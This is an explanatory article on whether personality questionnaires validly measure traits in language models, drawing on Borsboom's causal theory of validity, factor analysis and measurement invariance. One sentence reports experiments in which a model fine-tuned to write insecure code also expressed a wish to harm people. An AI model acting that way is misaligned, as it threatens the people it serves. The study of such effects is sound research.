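# Do Personality Test Scores Measure Real Traits in Language Models? Latent Variables, Causation and Test Validity

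## Personality tests, traits and language models as test-takers

A personality test is a questionnaire in which people rate how well short descriptions fit them. Psychologists turn the ratings into scores for characteristics such as extraversion. They usually treat a score as a measurement, assuming that the person has some degree of extraversion and that it partly causes their answers. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and publish the models' personality profiles. It is an open question whether a language model contains anything for such a profile to measure.

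Psychologists commonly define a personality trait as a relatively stable regularity in behaviour, feeling and thought. In *Personality Reported*, Shchebetenko distinguishes this regularity from people's reports of it. Someone who agrees that she is talkative may be summing up hundreds of conversations, but she may also be comparing herself with a quiet sister or repeating what her friends think of her. Her answer is indirect evidence of how she behaves. Specialists in testing call the property a test is meant to measure an attribute. They call it a latent trait when they cannot observe it and have to infer it from answers or behaviour.

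### Items, keying and scores

Personality researchers most often describe people along five broad traits, the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public-domain collection of statements for measuring these and other traits. One of its questionnaires has 50 statements, or items, ten for each Big Five trait. Respondents rate how accurately each item describes them as they generally are now, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate).

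Two of the ten extraversion items are "Am the life of the party" and "Don't talk a lot". Agreement with the first indicates more extraversion and agreement with the second indicates less, which makes the second a reverse-keyed item. Under the IPIP scoring rule a forward-keyed answer counts for its own number, a reverse-keyed answer counts for six minus its number, and the score is the sum. Three imagined respondents would score as follows on these two items alone:

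| Respondent | "Am the life of the party" | "Don't talk a lot" | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 5 | 1 | 5 + 5 | 10 |
| Fairly quiet | 2 | 4 | 2 + 2 | 4 |
| Agrees with both | 4 | 4 | 4 + 2 | 6 |

The respondent who agrees with both statements scores 6, halfway between the minimum of 2 and the maximum of 10. If both items had been forward-keyed, the same answers would have scored 8, and the respondent would have looked like an extravert. A tendency to favour one end of the scale whatever the item says is a response bias, and reverse-keyed items are the usual protection against it. The full extraversion scale has five items of each kind, so a person who answers "moderately accurate" throughout scores 30, the middle of the possible range of 10 to 50. The IPIP questionnaire also scatters the items for each trait and alternates the keying to encourage respondents to pay attention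 to the content.

### Correlation and factor analysis

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together across a group. If people who score high on "Am the life of the party" also tend to score high on "Don't talk a lot" (after reverse-scoring), the two items correlate positively. According to the IPIP, the average correlation among the ten extraversion items is 0.40, which is moderate. One answer is a poor guide to another, but the sum of all ten is much steadier than any single answer because influences specific to individual items partly cancel out.

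Test builders express this steadiness with Cronbach's alpha, which for standardised items depends only on the number of items and their average correlation. For ten items with an average correlation of 0.40, alpha is (10 × 0.40) / (1 + 9 × 0.40), or 0.87, and many researchers would call such a scale reliable. Alpha does not show why the items correlate. If most items are keyed in the same direction, a shared habit of agreeing can raise alpha just as a shared trait can. Alpha also does not measure stability over time, which requires testing the same people again. Scores on a four-item IPIP extraversion scale correlated 0.75 with scores on the same scale a year later.

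Fifty items form 1,225 pairs, which gives too many correlations to inspect by eye. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of unobserved dimensions, or factors, that would account for most of these correlations. Each item has a loading on each factor. When the factors are uncorrelated, the loading can be read as the correlation between the item and the factor. If a single factor accounts for the link between two items, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 imply a correlation of 0.42. Ten items with loadings of about 0.63 each would give the correlation of 0.40 between items on the extraversion scale.

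In a good Big Five test, the loadings fall into blocks. Extraversion items load strongly on one factor and hardly at all on the other four, and reverse-keyed items load with the opposite sign until their scores are reversed. Factor analysis finds dimensions that summarise the correlations between items, but it does not show what produced those correlations. Finding the blocks in human data therefore does not establish that there are five traits, though researchers who find them often say they have found five traits. Factor analysis also needs data from a group, because one respondent who takes the test once supplies no correlations.

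### How a language model takes a test

A language model is a neural network, which is made up of a very large number of simple computing units in connected layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the strengths of the connections weights. Training adjusts the weights, which then normally stay fixed while people use the system. Activations are the numbers that the units compute as they process a particular text. That text, called the context, consists of the instructions, the conversation so far, and the test item.

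Developers train language models in two main stages. In pre-training, they adjust a network's weights so that it predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they adjust the weights further, for instance by rewarding replies that people prefer. *Lecture 13* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on post-training, describes one form of it called character training, in which developers train particular traits, values and manners into the weights. As of mid-2026, there was little public research on character training.

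A trained language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the network computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software selects one according to a temperature setting. Suppose that after "Am the life of the party" the network gives a probability of 0.1 to the answer 5, 0.6 to 4 and 0.3 to 3. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable option, so the answer is 4. At temperature 1 it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, and over many runs the answers average 3.8.

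Researchers have used several versions of this procedure. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, set the temperature to zero. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave each item 30 times at temperature 1 and averaged the answers. For the seven of the 25 models whose probabilities were available, these averages had a correlation of 0.999 with averages computed from the probabilities. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, compared the probabilities of the response options directly, without sampling answers.

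The test item is part of a longer prompt. One template from *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) opens with a question about "your personality", followed by "I see myself as someone who" and the item. It then lists five permitted replies, from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly", with a warning that any other word makes the response invalid. Another template lists the replies in the opposite order.

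A researcher must also decide whether to give each item its own conversation or put all the items in one. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, distinguish three arrangements: single-item presentation, where each item has its own conversation; sequential presentation, where the items follow one another in the same conversation; and a battery, where all the items appear in one prompt. For 16 survey questions, the battery took one request and 723 input tokens, while single items took 16 requests and 4,288 input tokens. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) lists two risks of the battery: a language model with a short context window may lose part of the prompt, and individual items may get less attention.

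Presenting items as a battery rather than singly also changes the answers. Kreutner and colleagues had language models simulate the answers of 7,530 participants in an American election survey. With Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the battery brought the spread of answers within demographic groups about 8% closer to the human spread than single items did, but accuracy for individual participants hardly changed.

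Whether the test items share a conversation also affects what could cause the answers to agree. In a shared conversation, earlier answers can become part of the context for later ones, so a language model that has just accepted "Am the life of the party" may reject "Don't talk a lot" because that fits its earlier answer. In separate conversations, the model can't see its earlier answers, so any agreement must come from the weights or from wording that all the prompts share.

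When people take a personality test, the order of the items and the number of response options generally do not matter very much, according to the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP). Language models are more sensitive to such details. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 small language models five personas to play, and varied the wording of the persona, the instruction and the item, and the symbols for the options, without changing the meaning. For a substantial share of the items, these changes accounted for more of the explained variation in answers than the personas did.

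### Three diagrams

Suppose a group of respondents has taken the extraversion scale and their answers correlate. At least three diagrams could show how the correlation arose.

In the reflective model, one latent trait, such as extraversion, is the common cause of the item responses. Diagrams of the model show this with arrows running from the trait to each response. If someone could raise extraversion without directly changing anything else, all the responses would tend to become more extraverted.

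The arrows can also run the other way, from talkativeness, ease with strangers and liking for parties to "extraversion". Extraversion is then a formative index, a total that its components determine, as the results in ten events determine a decathlon score. Raising one component raises the total but need not change the other components.

The last diagram shows a network model, which has no "extraversion" in it. Arrows run between the behaviours or answers themselves. For example, a person who talks a lot gets invited to parties, meets people there, feels more at ease with strangers, and so talks more. A change in one behaviour or answer spreads to its neighbours, so the correlations arise without any common cause.

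Positive correlations are compatible with all three diagrams, so collecting more questionnaires of the same kind will not necessarily show which is correct. The answer affects what a score means. On the causal theory of validity, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores, and of the three diagrams, only the reflective one has the trait causing the answers.

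### What counts as a respondent

The claim that variation in extraversion causes variation in test scores is incomplete until we specify which individuals are being compared. This is usually obvious for people, but Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* that it is not obvious for language models. GPT-4 might be one individual whose answers vary a little, or a population from which each prompt draws a member. Both readings appear in the literature, where "respondent" refers to at least three different things.

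A respondent may mean a trained language model in its default condition. Meyer and colleagues tested 56 such models and counted each as one respondent, including different sizes from the same family, since each size is trained separately. The models differ in their weights, but also in architecture, size, training text and post-training, so a difference in scores has many possible sources. Repeated runs of one model do not add respondents in this sense. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) collected five ratings of each word from each of ten models and used the repetitions to estimate random noise, so that they would not mistake it for a difference between models.

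In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest that a language model is like an author, and the helpful Assistant that users talk to is like a character in the author's story. On that view, a default questionnaire describes the Assistant, and the same network can also produce many other characters. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is.

A respondent may also be a fine-tuned variant, a copy of a language model with weights changed by a little further training. Two variants of the same original share nearly everything except that training, so comparing them supports causal claims far better than comparing products from different companies. However, a developer who sets out to alter one trait may alter several. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which training a language model to write insecure code also led it to express a wish to harm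 people.

The respondent may instead be a prompted persona. Serapio-García and colleagues combined 50 short self-descriptions, such as "I like to remodel homes", with different instructions and response formats, and obtained 1,250 response profiles from each language model. The weights are the same in all 1,250 and only the context varies. Personas are useful in practice because they supply the variation that statistics need. When Sühr and colleagues left them out, the answers varied too little for a factor analysis, even at higher temperatures. One of their remedies was to fix the answer to the first item at each of the five options in turn and let the language model complete the other 59 in the same conversation. These "respondents" initially differ only in their first answer.

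A causal claim can hold for one of these groups and fail for another. An actor who plays an outgoing character on Monday and a shy one on Tuesday will fill in the questionnaire differently in each role, and the role causes the difference. This doesn't show that the same thing explains why two actors differ when they answer as themselves.

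## The causal theory of test validity

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, psychologists at the University of Amsterdam, set out the causal theory of validity in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). Under their definition, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if "the attribute exists" and "variations in the attribute causally produce variation in the measurement outcomes". The definition includes no conditions about correlations with other tests, usefulness or fairness. Borsboom's doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, gives the argument at greater length.

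### The two conditions

A mercury thermometer meets both conditions. Temperature exists, and would exist even if nobody had invented thermometers. When the temperature rises, the mercury expands and the column climbs. That process fully explains why the thermometer measures temperature.

The conditions can fail separately. Physicians once believed in black bile, a bodily fluid whose excess supposedly made people melancholy. A questionnaire to measure black bile would fail the existence condition even if the answers were consistent. A thermometer painted on a wall fails the causal condition, because the temperature is real but changes in it don't change the reading.

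The causal condition requires that differences in extraversion between respondents cause differences in their scores. It leaves open whether one respondent's extraversion caused that person's answers. Borsboom thinks this claim about a single person would be false or meaningless, because a trait of this kind describes how people differ rather than a process inside one person.

A year earlier, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden had shown how much the two claims can differ. Suppose that people at John's level of intelligence have a 0.70 chance of answering an item correctly. This could mean that John would get the item right on about 70 of 100 attempts. It could also mean that 70% of the people at his level always get it right and the others never do, so chance plays no part in John's answer. Testing each person once cannot separate these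 possibilities. A psychologist would have to give John the same item repeatedly, wiping his memory each time.

### The argument for the definition

The argument starts from the ordinary idea, put forward by Truman Kelley in 1927, that a valid test measures what it purports to measure. Borsboom then has to explain what measuring is, and he begins by distinguishing it from predicting.

Suppose a psychologist wants to predict how often people join in group discussions, using items that each correlate 0.4 with that behaviour. If four of the items also correlate 0.40 with one another, which is the average correlation between items on the IPIP extraversion scale, the sum of their standardised scores will correlate 4 × 0.4 / √(4 + 12 × 0.40), or 0.54, with the behaviour. If the four do not correlate with one another at all, the sum will correlate 4 × 0.4 / √4, or 0.80. The uncorrelated items therefore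 predict the behaviour much better, but items that all respond to one trait must correlate, and Cronbach's alpha for the uncorrelated four is zero. Picking items only for their predictive power therefore tends to produce a set that measures several different things.

A test can also correlate perfectly with an attribute without measuring it. In Borsboom's example, a microphone measures the loudness of thunder. Its readings may correlate perfectly with the brightness of the lightning, because the strength of the discharge and its distance from the observer determine both. But the microphone does not respond to light, so dimming the flash with a dark screen would not change the reading if the sound stayed the same.

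A correlation also depends on who or what is in the sample. If all the rods in a batch are the same length, the readings can't correlate with length, even though every reading is correct. The causal condition is still met, because the readings would have differed if the rods had differed in length. And since nearly everything in the social sciences correlates a little with nearly everything else, a correlational definition would make every test slightly valid for almost every attribute.

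The existence condition rests on a distinction between reference and meaning. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in meaning, but both refer to Venus. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a psychological construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, its lawful relations with other constructs and with observations. Borsboom objects that psychology's networks are too sparse to identify any one construct. Something associated with more general knowledge and less crime could be intelligence or years of schooling. A psychologist who says that a test measures intelligence therefore has to be referring to something in the world, and the claim is false if that thing doesn't exist.

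The argument also separates validity from validation, the research into whether a test is valid. In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh compare validity with truth and validation with verification. A test is valid for intelligence if its scores measure intelligence, even if nobody knows that they do, just as thermometers responded to temperature before physicists understood heat. Validity is also all or nothing on the causal definition, because variation in the attribute either affects the scores or does not. Reliability and similar statistics address the separate question of how precisely a test measures the attribute, which makes sense only if the test measures it at all.

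### Realism, constructivism and operationalism

Researchers use "latent variable" for both a symbol in a measurement model's equations and a number they compute from the test answers, usually a weighted sum. Borsboom and colleagues (2003) ask what in reality could link the two, and they consider three possibilities.

Operationalists hold that extraversion is nothing more than the score on the extraversion test. It would follow that every set of items has its own attribute. The IPIP's four-item and ten-item extraversion scales would measure two different attributes, and nobody could ask whether all the items on a scale measure the same one. The physicist Percy Bridgman, who proposed operationalism in the 1920s, later stopped claiming that it was a comprehensive theory of meaning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. But Borsboom (2006) complains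 in *The Attack of the Psychometricians* that psychologists tend to work as if operationalism were true, adding up the answers and treating the total as the attribute.

Constructivists hold that people made up the attribute, perhaps for good reasons, and that it need not exist apart from its measurement. Borsboom and colleagues reply with the example of a tester who gives John a higher score than Jane and concludes that John is more intelligent. Latent variable theory allows for the tester to be wrong and can even give the probability of the error, but the tester can be wrong only if there is a true order of John and Jane. This is a good argument about what users of these measurement models are committed to. It does not show that the commitment is correct, and a constructivist could answer that talk of error is part of what people made up.

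Realists hold that the attribute exists independently of measurement, but they need not believe any particular theory about it. Someone can believe that electrons exist and still regard every theory of them as an idealisation that is strictly false. Philosophers call belief in the things themselves entity realism. Theory realism is the further view that a theory is true or false according to whether it matches the world. The existence condition needs only entity realism. A psychologist can accept that extraversion exists and doubt that there are exactly five broad traits, or that answers rise in a straight line with the trait. In practice, researchers usually go further, because when they estimate a loading and give a margin of error, they assume the measurement model is right enough for the loading to have a true value.

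A measurement model can fit the data well even if the attribute it is meant to measure does not exist. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1978 demonstration in which Wood had people toss coins and treated the results as item responses. The tosses fitted the Rasch model, a standard measurement model for ability tests, perfectly, although there was no coin-tossing ability to measure. Good fit also does not establish what form an attribute takes. The correlations used in factor analysis cannot distinguish five continuous traits from six types of person.

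Borgstede, Buntins and Eggert, in *Clarifying the concept of validity*, reject the existence condition. They argue that an attribute needs only a definition, which a measurement model supplies if it fits the data. Any test that measures something therefore measures the attribute its model defines. For them, whether that attribute is "really" intelligence is a question of how well the technical term matches the everyday word. Wood's coins are a problem for this view, because a measurement model fitted them too. The point about words is harder to dismiss, because a score might track a real property of a chatbot that has little to do with what people call extraversion.

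### Objections and replies

Many validity theorists, including Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, apply the word "valid" to interpretations of test scores, not to tests. They reason that a test makes no claim, so it cannot be right or wrong. Borsboom answers with an imaginary test whose only instruction is to write down a number between 70 and 130. He interprets the results as measuring no psychological attribute. In his example, the numbers do not correlate with height, IQ or extraversion, which strongly supports this interpretation, yet the test is clearly invalid. Defenders may reply that they meant only interpretations of the form "this test measures that attribute". But such an interpretation is correct only if the test does measure the attribute, so they still need to explain what makes a test measure an attribute, which is the question the causal theory tries to answer.

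Much of this dispute is about the word "validity". Both sides agree that researchers gather evidence for and against interpretations of test scores. They disagree in substance about whether interpreting scores in terms of a trait can be sound when the trait does not exist.

Hogan Assessments, a company that sells personality tests, would abandon the concept of traits altogether. It argues that no anatomical or neurological structure corresponds to any of the proposed traits, so nobody can determine whether a test measures one. It also argues that the purpose of assessment is to predict outcomes, so a measure of sales performance is valid if it predicts sales performance. Borsboom can accept much of this, because he excludes tests built purely for prediction from his theory. He denies only that being useful is the same as measuring something. He points out that a well-known intelligence test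 comes in a big, heavy box that would be very useful for hitting people, but nobody counts this towards the test's validity.

Doing without traits has drawbacks, however. A prediction works as long as whatever links the scores to the outcome stays in place, and a user who does not know what the link is cannot tell when it will break. *Problems in Causation and Validity*, a chapter of the book *Frontiers of Test Validity Theory*, lists three advantages of believing that an attribute causes the answers, including reason to expect that the answers will change when the attribute does and that the statistical patterns will persist. Prediction can also conceal bias. Borsboom cites a result that Roger Millsap published in 1997. Suppose that two groups differ in their average level of a trait, and that the same formula predicts job performance from test scores in both. Under realistic conditions,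 the test must then be measuring the trait differently in the two groups. An employer who checked only the predictions would miss this. A sales manager whose applicants and products stay much the same may never need more than prediction, but developers keep retraining language models, and any retraining could break the link between scores and outcome.

Joel Michell objects that psychological attributes may lack the kind of structure that lets numbers represent lengths. One rod can be longer than another, and two rods laid end to end can equal the length of a third. Borsboom and colleagues report Michell's 1986 point that two people with quite different patterns of answers can get the same IQ score. The same happens with the two extraversion items scored earlier, where a person who answers 4 to both statements and a person who answers 2 to both each get 6 points. On the theory that measurement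 means representing observed relations in numbers, such totals are not measurements, and hardly any psychological test is valid. *Validity and Truth* concluded from such cases that the meaning of validity depends partly on which theory of measurement one chooses. Borsboom soon withdrew that conclusion in favour of the causal definition.

The causal definition survives Michell's objection because differences can be causes without being quantities. Blood groups, for example, differ in kind, and those differences cause different laboratory test results. If people came in six personality types, a questionnaire could still be a valid test of type. Total scores order people along a single line by definition, as Borsboom points out, but it does not follow that the attribute does. Reading a score of 38 as more extraversion than a score of 34 therefore assumes an order that neither condition of the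 causal definition establishes. *Quantitative psychology under scrutiny* makes the related argument that numbers derived from differences between individuals cannot reflect magnitudes that belong to any one of them.

The causal condition may also be too permissive, because it makes a test valid for every attribute that affects its scores, a consequence Borsboom accepts. The height of grass can measure the genetic quality of the seed, and if a gardener has mown half the lawn, it also measures the presence of the lawn mower. Scores on an IQ test depend on motivation, reading ability and dyslexia as well as intelligence. Researchers single out one attribute by choosing respondents who do not differ in the others, or by blocking the others' influence. For instance, they try to stop people from giving the answers that look best by telling them that a personality test has no right answers.

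Taken literally, the definition makes a bathroom scale a valid measure of height. Taller people weigh more partly because they are taller, so variation in height produces variation in the scale's reading. Yet Borsboom says that the scale does not measure height, even though height and weight correlate at about 0.80. To exclude the scale, the definition would have to say something about how an attribute is supposed to affect the score.

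Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to focus on the processes that carry an attribute's effect to the scores, and less on how the attribute relates to other attributes. In a thermometer, the process is the expansion of mercury. The question "What is your age?" works because people know how old they are and will usually say. Psychologists seldom have a comparable account for broad traits. Borsboom describes the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort faces and words as fast as they can and researchers infer hidden racial preferences from the reaction times. The test appeared in 1998 without any formal account of how a preference would affect those times. By 2006 more than 420 papers had cited it. A detailed analysis of its measurement model came out only then, and it suggested that the usual scoring was quite problematic.

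### What the conditions require of a language model

For a language model, the existence condition requires an attribute that can be described without mentioning the questionnaire. A tendency to write talkative, sociable replies might qualify, but a tendency to choose extraverted answers would not, because it defines the trait by the test, as operationalism does. The attribute does not have to belong to a natural object. Borsboom imagines measuring Donald Duck's aggression by counting aggressive acts in five randomly chosen minutes of film. Donald Duck is fictional, but there is still a fact about how aggressive he is across all his films. So if the Assistant that users talk to is something like a character in a story, that alone does not make its traits unreal.

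The Donald Duck case is less convincing about causation. The count from five minutes of film resembles the overall level because those minutes are a sample of the films. Questionnaire answers, however, are not a sample of the behaviour they describe. If a language model agrees with "Am the life of the party", some process has to connect that answer with its sociable replies elsewhere. A person can answer by remembering parties, but a language model has never been to one, so anyone who claims that the test is valid has to propose a different process.

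Something like the thunder and lightning case could plausibly occur in language models. Suppose that post-training makes a model talkative and separately makes it agree with sociable statements about itself. Across many models with different amounts of this training, test scores could predict talkativeness almost perfectly even though talkativeness had no effect on the scores. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to change a model's talkativeness without directly altering its self-descriptions, and then check whether its answers changed.

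The sensitivity to wording that Schwager, Hau and colleagues found does not refute validity in this sense, because scores that depend strongly on the phrasing of an item may also depend on a trait. But until researchers have accounted for phrasing, for example by averaging over many versions of each item, they have no good reason to read the score as a level of the trait.

Language models are easier to study than people in one respect. Nobody can wipe John's memory between attempts at an item, but starting a new conversation does much the same for a language model whose weights stay fixed. The 30 repetitions of each item that Contreras collected come close to the imaginary experiment. Researchers can therefore observe how much one language model's answers vary instead of inferring it from a population. This matters because, according to Borsboom and colleagues, a causal claim about a population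 need not hold for its members. Even if differences in extraversion among 56 language models caused the differences in their scores, making one of them more extraverted might not change its answers.

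## The reflective model: one trait behind many answers

The reflective model turns the claim that a trait causes the answers into an equation that researchers can compare with data. For each item,

response = intercept + loading × trait + error,

or, in the usual symbols, Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ. The intercept is the average answer among respondents whose trait level is zero, and researchers usually set zero at the group average. The loading is the number of points by which the expected answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The error covers everything else that affects the answer to that item. Suppose "Am the life of the party" has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.8, and the unit is one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Respondents one unit above average in extraversion will then give an average answer of 3.8, and one of them who answers 5 has an error of 1.2.

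Borsboom points out that this is an ordinary regression, except that the trait can't be observed. Testing the equation therefore requires more than one item, along with a further assumption called local independence. Under this assumption, answers to different items are unrelated among respondents with the same level of the trait. In a whole group, people who agree with "Am the life of the party" are more likely to agree with "Start conversations". Among people who are equally extraverted, knowing one answer should not help predict the other, because extraversion is assumed to be the only thing connecting them.

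Two items with nearly the same wording can break this assumption, since a respondent who misreads one will probably misread the other. Giving a language model all the items in one conversation can also break it, because the model's earlier answers become part of the input for later ones.

### A pattern that data can refute

Take four items, A, B, C and D, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and rescale the answers so that each item has a standard deviation of 1. If one trait is all that connects the items, each correlation is the product of two loadings:

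| Pair | A–B | A–C | A–D | B–C | B–D | C–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

There are three ways to divide four items into two pairs. Multiplying the correlations of opposite pairs gives

0.56 × 0.30 = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168.

The products agree because each contains all four loadings once. A researcher can check whether they agree without knowing any of the loadings. If the correlation between C and D had been 0.50, the first product would have been 0.28 while the others stayed at 0.168. Something other than the trait would then have to connect C with D. Statisticians call these equalities tetrad constraints, and *Algebraic Factor Analysis* describes them as the best known constraints that a factor model puts on observed data. Sample correlations are never exact, so researchers test whether the products differ by more than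 chance would produce.

The test detects only some wrong structures. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012) compares four items that share one latent cause with four items that have two. The table shows this comparison for the same loadings, assuming that the two traits correlate at 0.5.

| What lies behind the items | AB × CD | AC × BD | AD × BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trait | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
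| One trait behind A and B, another behind C and D | 0.168 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| One trait behind A, B and C, another behind D | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.084 |

The last structure passes even though it contains two traits. An analyst who assumed a single trait would find a perfect fit and conclude that D was a weak item, with a loading of 0.25.

Charles Spearman, who introduced factor analysis in 1904, believed that equal products were enough to establish a single factor. According to *Star graphs induce tetrad correlations* (2013), Heywood proved in 1931 that they are not. For example, the correlations 0.77, 0.66, 0.55, 0.42, 0.35 and 0.30, in the order of the first table, are possible in real data, and all three products equal 0.231. But a single factor would have to give item A a loading of 1.1, which is impossible because a loading on this scale is a correlation and cannot exceed 1.

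The equalities also depend on answers rising in a straight line with the trait. Answers on a five-point scale can't go above five, so they must level off for very extraverted respondents. *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (2025) addresses the problem that curved relations cause for the classical test.

The number of restrictions grows with the number of items. With ten items, a single factor must reproduce 45 correlations from ten loadings. Researchers usually test all the restrictions together with confirmatory factor analysis. They specify in advance which items belong to which trait, then measure how closely the correlations implied by that model match the observed ones. Established questionnaires often fit poorly even when people answer them. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the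 lens of latent variables*, gave a 60-item test of six traits to 365 people in the United Kingdom. The human answers scored 0.75 on a common fit index, where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want at least 0.90. A poor fit in a language model's answers is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers have also given the same test to people and analysed their answers in the same way.

### Why a good fit does not establish a common cause

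Measurement models are statistically equivalent when they predict the same data, so that no amount of data of that kind can favour one over the other. The models mentioned earlier, one with five continuous traits and one with six personality types, are equivalent in the correlations they predict. Borsboom gives another pair that imply the same correlations, one with a single latent variable behind five items and the other with two. He also cites a 1981 proof by Suppes and Zanotti, which implies that for any three yes-or-no items answered by the same group, someone can construct a latent variable that makes the answers locally independent. With so few items, local independence therefore rules out no pattern of answers unless the researcher adds assumptions about the form of the latent variable.

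An equivalent model need not contain a common cause. *Network Psychometrics* (Epskamp, Maris and colleagues, 2016) shows that a class of network models gives exactly the same probabilities for every pattern of answers as a class of latent variable models.

The common cause may also be something other than the trait the test is meant to measure. If respondents differ only in how readily they agree with statements, yes-saying alone causes all the correlations, the products are equal, and a one-factor model fits perfectly. Reverse-keyed items can expose this, though not through the product test. If D is reverse-keyed, its correlations with A, B and C change sign. Each product contains one of these correlations, so all three products become −0.168 and remain equal. The signs of the loadings are more informative, because yes-saying, unlike extraversion, pushes raw answers to forward-keyed and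 reverse-keyed items in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues use this difference to separate trait from response bias in language models' answers.

### A test that uses something outside the questionnaire

If fit among the items is such weak evidence, researchers need evidence from outside the questionnaire. In *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020) distinguish between basic and structural factor models. A basic model describes only how the items correlate. A structural model adds the causal claims that anything affecting the items does so through the trait, and that the items themselves affect nothing else. Researchers often show that the basic model fits and then assume that the structural one holds.

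The structural model has a consequence that data can contradict. Suppose that some treatment raises extraversion by half a standard deviation. Since the treatment can reach the items only through extraversion, the answers to A, B, C and D must rise by 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25. Dividing each change by the item's loading gives 0.5 every time. If A, B and C rose as predicted and D did not move, the structural model would be false, however well the basic model fitted. In general, for any two items i and j,

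λᵢ × (difference in average Xⱼ) = λⱼ × (difference in average Xᵢ),

where the differences are between any two values of the outside variable. This variable need not be a treatment. It can be a later outcome, or something that neither affects the trait nor results from it. Researchers do not have to remove confounding either, because under the structural model a confounded association must follow the loadings as well.

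VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the test to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a five-item questionnaire whose original paper has more than 34,000 citations. The scale has a high Cronbach's alpha, and one factor seems to explain much of the variation in the answers. In an earlier study of 12,998 Americans, people who scored in the top third had 0.74 times the risk of dying over the next four years as people who scored in the bottom third. When four of the items were considered individually, this ratio ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. For the fifth item, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost ...", it was 0.98, which is almost no association.

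With death as the outside variable and 12,135 complete records, the test rejected the structural model. The probability of so large a discrepancy by chance was about 1 in 90 billion. A second version of the test avoids estimating the loadings but needs an outside variable with at least three values, so the researchers divided people into four groups by survival and earlier exercise. It rejected the model just as clearly. One item had almost no relation to an outcome that the other four all predicted, so the rejection was not just due to a trivial departure from the model, which could be enough in a sample this large.

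If the structural model is rejected, the items may have effects of their own, there may be several latent variables, or there may be none. The scale can still be useful as a summary. It can also still be valid on the causal theory, because life satisfaction could affect all five answers while something else connects mortality with four of them. Passing the test with many different outside variables would be evidence for the structural model, but would not prove it. A response bias could also pass if the outside variables affected the answers only by making respondents more inclined to agree.

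A treatment that directly affects only two items changes the correlations between items, and once enough respondents have had the treatment, the original factor may no longer fit the data. Post-training could be such a treatment for language models. For example, training a chatbot to deny having feelings may change its answers only to those items on a scale that mention feelings. Researchers can also supply the outside variable much more easily than in studies of people, because they can randomly assign instructions or extra training and see which answers change.

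### Comparing one group with another

Claims that a chatbot is more agreeable than the average person compare two groups, and they require the equation to be the same in both. The formal condition is measurement invariance, which William Meredith defined in 1993. It requires that respondents with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to:

F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ).

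Researchers often test weaker versions. Metric invariance requires only equal loadings, and scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well.

Suppose an extraversion item has an intercept of 3 in both people and chatbots, but a loading of 0.8 in people and 0.4 in chatbots. An average answer of 3.8 then indicates a trait level of +1 in people and +2 in chatbots. If both groups have a true level of +1, people average 3.8 and chatbots 3.4, so people look more extraverted. If both have a true level of −1, people average 2.2 and chatbots 2.6, so chatbots look more extraverted. In each case the groups have the same trait level, and their scores differ only because the loadings differ. Unequal intercepts are a simpler problem because they add a constant to one group's answers, which gives groups with the same average trait different average scores.

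In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) illustrate the check with an item about being inventive. Its loading on openness was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. They conclude that the item cannot measure the personality of language models. But these are standardised loadings, which also depend on how much the respondents differ. If the runs varied only a third as much in openness as people do, a loading of 0.60 would fall to about 0.24 even though the item worked as before. A fair comparison needs loadings in the original units, or groups with a similar spread. The same items must also belong together in both groups. Peereboom and colleagues could not run a formal invariance test because their GPT answers did not meet that requirement.

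Invariance can also fail between two language models. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a benchmark with 1,763 questions in law and 303 in chemistry. Extra training on legal questions raises a model's average score, but not its general intelligence. Similarly, training on a few self-descriptions could raise a chatbot's agreeableness score without making it more agreeable.

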